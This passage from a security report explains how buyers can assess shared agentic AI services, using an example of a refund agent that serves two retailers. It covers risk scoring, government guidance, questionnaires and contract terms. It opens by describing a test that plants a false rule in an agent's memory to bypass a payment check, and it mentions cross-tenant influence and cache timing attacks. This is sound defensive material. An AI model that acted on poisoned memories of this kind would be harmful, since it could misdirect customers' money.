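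The tester also has to confirm that the agent saved the false rule. If it didn't, the later request never tested the payment check. In that case, the tester can write the rule into memory directly and rerun the second half of the test.

### Scoring the risks with AIVSS

To decide which flows to fix first, the supplier can use OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which rates each risk from 0 to 10. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). AIVSS starts from CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, and adds to it based on what the agent can do.

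The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. The formulas are

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

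In OWASP's example of memory poisoning, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8, and the factors add up to 7.5. The uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 3.1, for a final score of 8.9, the top of the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

People who use the same instructions tend to agree on the band. Aviv and colleagues had eight people rate a selection of their payment threats with an earlier version, 0.5, and the bands matched the original assessor's in 111 of 120 ratings. This agreement does not show that risks with higher scores do more harm.

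The score also depends heavily on the formula. Version 0.5 averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the factors. Under that formula, OWASP's memory example would get (5.8 + 7.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 6.5, a Medium risk, if the factor scores carried over unchanged.

Assessors can reasonably disagree about the factors as well. OWASP gives the public relations agent a full point for self-modification because the agent retrieves poisoned text, but the scoring guide reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or can write and run code. Without that point, the example would score 8.4.

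The mitigation factor is an even bigger problem. Multiplying the maximum score of 10 by 0.67 gives 6.7, so calling the defences "strong" takes any risk out of the High and Critical bands. OWASP describes 0.67 as provisional and requires evidence that a strong defence works in practice. The supplier should claim the 0.67 factor only after passing tests like those above.

AIVSS is also poor at separating serious risks. Of OWASP's ten worked examples, all with weak or no mitigation, seven score Critical and three score High. OWASP advises against averaging scores or ranking risks within a band. The supplier cannot copy a score from someone else's system either. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), for example, scored a token-wasting attack higher in a scenario where the attacker needed no special privileges than in its general analysis.

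The factors are probably more useful to the retailers' supplier than the total, because they show that the payment tool's broad access and the agent's persistent memory make an ordinary flaw worse. The supplier can reduce both. Within a band, it could start with the flaws that could cost the most money or expose the most shoppers.

### The May 2026 government guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, announced by CISA (2026) on 1 May 2026, recommends building a threat model before deployment, using current lists such as those from OWASP and MITRE ATLAS. It groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

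| Label | What the guidance recommends | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Minimum permissions, a fresh check on each request, and no unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants | How to combine the permissions of a user, several agents and a task |
| Tenant | Isolation between agents and between parts of a system | Customers who share a service |
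| Trust | Agents that consider how far to trust each data source, and logs of what they retrieved | The trust level of a summary |
| Lifetime | Credentials that expire when the job ends | Expiry dates for memories |

The guidance supports the authority label most strongly. It doesn't mention tenants, so a supplier could follow all of it without testing whether one customer can reach another. To decide what to trust, it relies partly on the agent's own judgement, which is less safe than using a program to track sources.

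The guidance also includes advice that the labels don't cover. It recommends limiting the resources an agent can use and rehearsing how to detect and recover from a compromised agent. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action.

The guidance's most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays refunds and reads home addresses hardly fits that description. The supplier could start by having the refund agent prepare payments for staff to make, which would take staff time but limit early mistakes. The guidance also recommends adding autonomy in stages, so the supplier could let the agent pay small refunds once it has passed the tests.

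The agencies also warn that checking components separately is not enough, and recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An STPA team starts with a harmful outcome and asks how the system's commands could produce it even if every part works as designed. For the command "pay this refund", the team would ask what happens if the payment goes to the wrong person, comes too late or happens twice. A slow reply from the bank might make the refund agent try again and refund the same lamp twice. The four labels would not reveal this problem because none of them would change.

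## What to ask a supplier

Company A can't inspect its supplier's code, and the supplier would rightly refuse to let it probe company B's live data. Before signing a contract, company A usually relies on a security questionnaire, a set of written questions about how the supplier protects its service. The answers show company A where to look more closely and put the supplier's claims in writing.

Audits, certificates and tests provide other kinds of evidence. Suppose the supplier claims that a refund session can use only one company's payment credential.

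| Method | How it checks the claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier answers, sometimes with an explanation | An answer that is mistaken, out of date or untrue |
| Audit | An auditor examines settings, logs and a sample of sessions | Sessions outside the sample; later changes |
| Certificate | A certification body confirms that the supplier met a standard | Anything outside the standard or the certificate's scope |
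| Test | A tester tries to pay from the wrong company's account | Routes the tester didn't try |

Suppliers sometimes blur these differences. For example, a supplier that advertises a listing in STAR, the Cloud Security Alliance's public registry, may only have submitted a self-assessment. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), that is enough for Level 1 of STAR for AI, while Level 2 requires a third-party audit.

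Certificates can also cover less than their names suggest. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, leaves general IT security to other standards, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. Bregkou compared it with the Alliance's 247 controls and found that 104 had no equivalent in AIUC-1, which deliberately leaves 97 of those to the other standards. If the supplier shows company A only an AIUC-1 certificate, the company should also ask for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

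### What the main questionnaires cover

The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is the most detailed of the main frameworks on agents and shared services. Its 247 controls come with a 320-question questionnaire, the AI-CAIQ. *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), released on 23 June, has a section where suppliers justify their answers and provide evidence. Buyers should read that section first. They should also check which version the supplier completed, because in October 2025 *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) gave 1.0.2 as the version to submit for STAR Level 1.

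The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) describes what each control involves in practice. The table lists the most relevant controls, each with a question it leaves open.

| Control | What an auditor checks | What a buyer still needs to ask |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-11, agent boundaries | Each agent's role, permitted actions and APIs; technical limits; confirmation steps in sensitive areas | How do permissions combine when one agent hands work to another? |
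| AIS-13, sandboxing | Isolation, network limits, and tests of movement between systems | Can two tenants' sandboxes write to the same service? |
| AIS-14, caches | An inventory of caches, separation between users, and protection against timing attacks | Does the inventory include the model supplier's KV cache? |
| I&S-06, tenant separation | Session handling, access limits, periodic tests, and alerts on access across tenants | Can one tenant influence another's agent without reading its data? |
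| DSP-16, deletion | Retention periods and deletion logs, including for AI interaction history | Does deletion reach summaries of the deleted text? |

The cache control goes further than OWASP's advice to classify and redact, because it directly covers separate caches and timing attacks. But the inventory in the guidelines, which lists items such as prompt histories and stored answers, doesn't name the KV cache. An application builder could easily leave the KV cache out, since another company often runs it.

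Another control, IAM-18, limits agents to the tools they need for the task. Its six audit steps mostly concern who can configure an agent, how its credentials are stored and what it logs. An auditor could complete all six without noticing that the refund agent has a tool it never uses. Company A should ask for the list of tools under AIS-11 and challenge any that a refund doesn't require.

The matrix is weakest on memory. It seems to have no separate control for an agent's long-term memory, though its controls on data sources, poisoning and deletion cover parts of the problem. A catalogue from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, lists "Agent State Persistence Poisoning" as a separate risk and isolation between agents as a countermeasure. A buyer in any industry could use those two headings when questioning a supplier.

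The SIG, from the supplier-risk organisation Shared Assessments, is a general questionnaire that thousands of companies use. According to Shared Assessments' *Coming Soon*, the 2026 edition, released in September 2025, added references to ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI, so that buyers could assess how a supplier collects data and trains, deploys and monitors models. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* notes that the edition added no new risk domains but made AI governance a standard requirement. In March 2026, Shared Assessments (2026) moved the SIG from a spreadsheet to a new format without changing its content.

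That announcement describes the AI additions in terms of fairness, transparency and accountability, and doesn't mention agents, memory or tenants. A supplier could govern its AI very well in these respects and still pay company A's refund from company B's account.

HECVAT is a free questionnaire for colleges and universities. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced new and updated questions on AI and privacy, and SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?* counts 321 questions in the current version, 4.1.6. The retailers would have needed permission to adopt it, because EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* requires this of organisations outside higher education. A university that receives a completed HECVAT or SIG can search it for the words "agent", "memory" and "tenant", then send its own questions on any topic that is missing.

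### "Is customer data isolated?"

The retailers' supplier could truthfully answer yes to this common question, because every document and memory has a company label. But Company A would not learn from that answer that the payment tool holds both companies' credentials, or that the two retailers may share a KV cache. Company A would learn more from three narrower questions.

The first question is where the program gets the tenant identifier. It should come from the session record for every search, tool call and cache lookup. The supplier should answer for each component separately, because components can differ. The retailers' mail program, for example, sets the identifier safely, while the payment tool takes it from a model's message.

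Company A should also ask which caches are shared, and with whom. A supplier that says "We don't cache customer data" may be describing only its own software, and the company that runs the model may still cache that data. If the supplier buys model access through a gateway, it should be able to explain what separates the two retailers there, such as a different account or cache salt for each.

Finally, company A should ask when someone last tested isolation, and compare that date with the date of the last major change. A clean test in March doesn't cover a memory store that the supplier added in June. The test should have checked whether one tenant can influence another's agent, as well as whether data leaks between tenants.

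### Fifteen questions to add

The questions below cover what the standard questionnaires leave out or treat briefly. The answers in the last column may be true, but they don't settle the question.

| Question | Evidence to request | Answer that should prompt follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent chains** | | |
| Whose permissions limit an agent when it acts for someone else? | The access rule, and a log of a request that it blocked | "Every agent has its own secure account" |
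| What can each agent do without approval, and what does the approver see? | A list of actions and limits; a screenshot of the approval screen | "There is always a human in the loop" |
| What happens if a connected tool changes its description or behaviour? | The record of the last change and who reviewed it | "We only use trusted partners" |
| Can you trace one action back to the original request? | A full trace of a test refund through every agent | "We keep all logs for a year" |
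| **Memory** | | |
| What makes an agent save a memory, and which outsiders can influence it? | The write rules, including automatic summaries | "It only remembers what users tell it to" |
| Does a summary keep the source and trust level of the original text? | The stored record of a test email and its summary | "We scan everything for prompt injection" |
| How do you find and delete everything based on one memory? | Results of a test deletion, including a new session afterwards | "Users can delete memories in their settings" |
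| Have you tested plausible false facts as well as hostile commands? | Test cases, models, dates, and results for writing, retrieval and use | One success rate with no definition |
| **Shared infrastructure** | | |
| Where do you set the tenant identifier, and can a user or model change it? | A data-flow diagram and a test with a false identifier | "The agent adds it to each request" |
| Which caches, code environments, logs and internal services do tenants share? | An inventory showing what separates tenants in each, including at subcontractors | "All data is encrypted" |
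| Which credentials work for more than one tenant? | A list of accounts for connected systems and model suppliers | "We keep all keys in a vault" |
| When did you last test isolation, and what failed? | A dated report with its scope, and the retest | "Our annual penetration test was clean" |
| **Incident response** | | |
| How would you notice one tenant reading or influencing another's agent? | The alert rules and a recent test alert | "It has never happened" |
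| How quickly can you disable one agent, tool or memory without stopping the service? | Timings from the last drill | "We would restore a backup" |
| When would you tell us about a suspected failure at a subcontractor? | The notice terms in the subcontractor's contract | "We comply with all applicable laws" |

The common reassurance that "all data is encrypted" does not rule out leaks between customers. Encryption protects data on a stolen disk or in an intercepted message, but the service has to decrypt company B's notes before it can use them, so a missing filter can still put those notes, in readable form, into company A's session.

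Some of this evidence is sensitive. A detailed diagram or test report would help an attacker, and a trace might contain another customer's data. The supplier can reasonably ask for a confidentiality agreement, show a report on a call without sending it, or use test accounts. Refusing to provide any evidence on security grounds is less reasonable.

### Grades instead of yes or no

A maturity framework grades a practice on a scale, from having no process to following one routinely and checking that it works. OWASP published one for agentic AI in June 2026. Grades suit questions about agents better than yes-or-no answers do, because many controls are partly in place and a supplier that has to choose will usually say yes.

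SANS, a security training organisation, uses a scale from 0 to 5 for agents' identities and permissions. A supplier scores 0 or 1 if agents share credentials with people or other services. It scores 2 if some agents have their own credentials, and 3 if every agent has its own identity, limited access and a named human owner. To score 4, it must replace and remove credentials automatically, and to score 5, it must grant permissions only when an agent needs them.

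The retailers' supplier might give itself a 3 because its two agents have separate accounts. But its payment tool can reach both companies' money, so access isn't properly limited and the supplier deserves a 2. Company A should ask what evidence supports each grade and which product the grade applies to. It should also look at the lowest grades before any average, because good scores for training and paperwork can't make up for a shared payment credential.

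### Who is responsible for what

The AI Controls Matrix divides duties among model providers, orchestrated service providers, application providers, cloud providers and customers. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) defines orchestrated service providers as companies whose platforms integrate and govern models. In this report, that is the company that provides the agent platform. Cloud providers supply the underlying machines, and Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) includes tenant isolation in the audit of these providers.

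The retailers' supplier is the application builder. The table shows one sensible way to divide the main duties, assuming the builder rents its agent platform from another company.

| Duty | Model supplier | Agent platform | Application builder | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating tenants | Separates the accounts it can tell apart | Keeps each tenant's identity on every request | Sets the tenant from the session | Controls its own staff's access |
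| Limiting agents | Trains the model to resist injection | Enforces permissions on each tool call | Gives each agent only the tools it needs | Sets refund limits and approves exceptions |
| Protecting memory | Secures any memory it stores itself | Records sources and expiry dates | Decides what agents may save and use | Keeps its written policies current |
| Deleting data | Deletes stored prompts and cache entries | Deletes memories, vectors and copies | Passes on each request and checks the result | Identifies the data to delete |
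| Handling incidents | Reports failures that affect its users | Preserves traces | Investigates across tenants and tells customers | Reports suspicious refunds or replies |

Under the matrix, an application builder should label each control as its own responsibility, inherited from a supplier, or left to the customer. The "inherited" label needs the most scrutiny. For example, the builder can inherit cache separation from the model supplier only if it gives each retailer an account or salt that the supplier's system can use. Otherwise, the retailers still share a cache, even though each company can say it did its part.

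Subcontractors create more of these gaps. Suppose the supplier hires a monitoring company that keeps a full trace of every session for a year. A shopper asks company A to delete their data, and the supplier clears its own databases. The monitoring company keeps the trace because nobody told it about the request. Its contract makes the supplier responsible for passing on deletion requests, but the supplier's deletion program covers only systems the supplier runs.

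Buyers often ask for a list of subprocessors, the subcontractors that handle personal data. The Cloud Security Alliance's controls matrix requires the supplier to disclose them before they start processing the data, which would have alerted company A to the monitoring company. But the list may leave out a tool that sends text to an agent without receiving personal data, and that text could still change what the agent does. Company A should also ask for the inventory of all third-party services, which the matrix covers in a separate control, and ask who would check each service after a change.

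### From answers to contract terms

A supplier's answer describes its service at the time of asking. To rely on that answer for longer, the buyer needs a matching term in the contract. The periods below are examples, and a lawyer should adapt the wording.

| Subject | Wording that gives little protection | Term to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The supplier may update the service at any time | 30 days' notice of a new model, memory system, subcontractor or tool with access to A's data or agent |
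| Testing | The customer may read the annual audit report | The right to test isolation between two test companies every year and after major changes, with a deadline for fixes and retests |
| Deletion | The supplier deletes customer data on request | Deletion of originals, vectors, cached copies and derived summaries within 30 days, by subcontractors too, with evidence |
| Incidents | The supplier reports confirmed, material breaches | Notice within 48 hours of reasonably suspecting that another tenant read A's data or influenced its agent |

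The Cloud Security Alliance lists change management, incident communication and a right to audit among the minimum contents of a service agreement. For the period after the contract ends, the agreement should also cover the format of the customer's data, how long the supplier keeps it, which data the customer can retrieve, and deletion. These terms are a good start, but a supplier can include all of them without mentioning agent memory or influence between tenants.

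Notice of a new model matters because a defence that works with one model may fail with another. The supplier won't always control the timing, since model providers retire old versions and some security fixes can't wait a month. The contract could allow urgent changes with immediate notice, provided the supplier repeats the main tests soon afterwards.

Deadlines for reporting incidents can also add up. Suppose a cloud provider has 72 hours to tell the agent platform about a failure, the platform has 72 hours to tell the supplier, and the supplier has 72 hours to tell company A. Company A could wait up to nine days even if everyone meets their deadline. It should ask for every deadline in the chain before agreeing to one with the supplier.

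The word "material" can also give a supplier a reason not to report an incident. If someone at company B changed the rules that company A's agent applied, the supplier might decide that there was nothing to report if no personal data leaked. A contract can prevent this by listing influence between tenants as a reportable incident. The right to see proof that a problem was fixed is also useful. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* includes a check on whether the customer requires vendors to demonstrate fixes with evidence.

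A small retailer may be unable to negotiate any of this with a large supplier. It can still limit what it hands over, for example by keeping its payment credential to itself and having its own staff pay the refunds that the agent prepares.

### How far to trust the answers

Questionnaires can be unreliable because suppliers are assessing themselves. They want the sale, and the salesperson who returns the form may know little about the memory store. Good public data on how often the answers are wrong is hard to find, so there is little evidence for either trusting questionnaires or dismissing them. Researchers could collect this data by running the same isolation tests on many suppliers' systems and comparing the results with each supplier's answers.

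Suppliers' honest mistakes may be as big a problem as dishonesty. A supplier using one of the leaky gateways that Sun and colleagues tested could have sincerely said that its customers were isolated. So could a company that built several customers' agents in one Dialogflow CX project before Google's fix.

Long forms make careful answers less likely. At ten minutes a question, the AI-CAIQ's 320 questions would take a supplier more than 53 hours. Software companies now offer to do much of this work with AI. ProcessUnity, which sells supplier-review tools, has announced a feature that answers detailed assessment questions from the documents provided. Buyers are also automating their reviews. In August 2026, EDUCAUSE (2026) offered a session on using generative AI to analyse HECVAT answers and write follow-up questions, and on the risks of doing so.

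Using AI to fill in a security form from policy documents could help if it frees people to investigate the difficult answers. But the AI can only report what those documents contain. If the policy states that tenants are isolated, the form will too, whether or not anyone has tested the isolation. Requests for a dated test, a trace or a demonstration are harder to satisfy from policy documents.

A written answer to a questionnaire can commit the supplier to something, but the commitment may be weaker than it looks. Many contracts have a clause under which the contract replaces everything the parties said earlier, and this could exclude the questionnaire. Company A should have the important answers attached to the contract, with a duty on the supplier to correct them if they stop being true.

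Questionnaires are also useful for finding out what a supplier doesn't know about its own system. If the supplier can't name the caches it shares or explain where the tenant identifier comes from, it probably hasn't tested them. A supplier that admits it doesn't know and gives a date for finding out deserves more trust than one that immediately says yes without evidence.

A buyer with little time should ask for one live demonstration before reading 300 answers. The supplier could open a session for one of two test companies and request a refund on the other's order while the buyer watches. If the refund goes through, the buyer should not give the supplier its payment credential.
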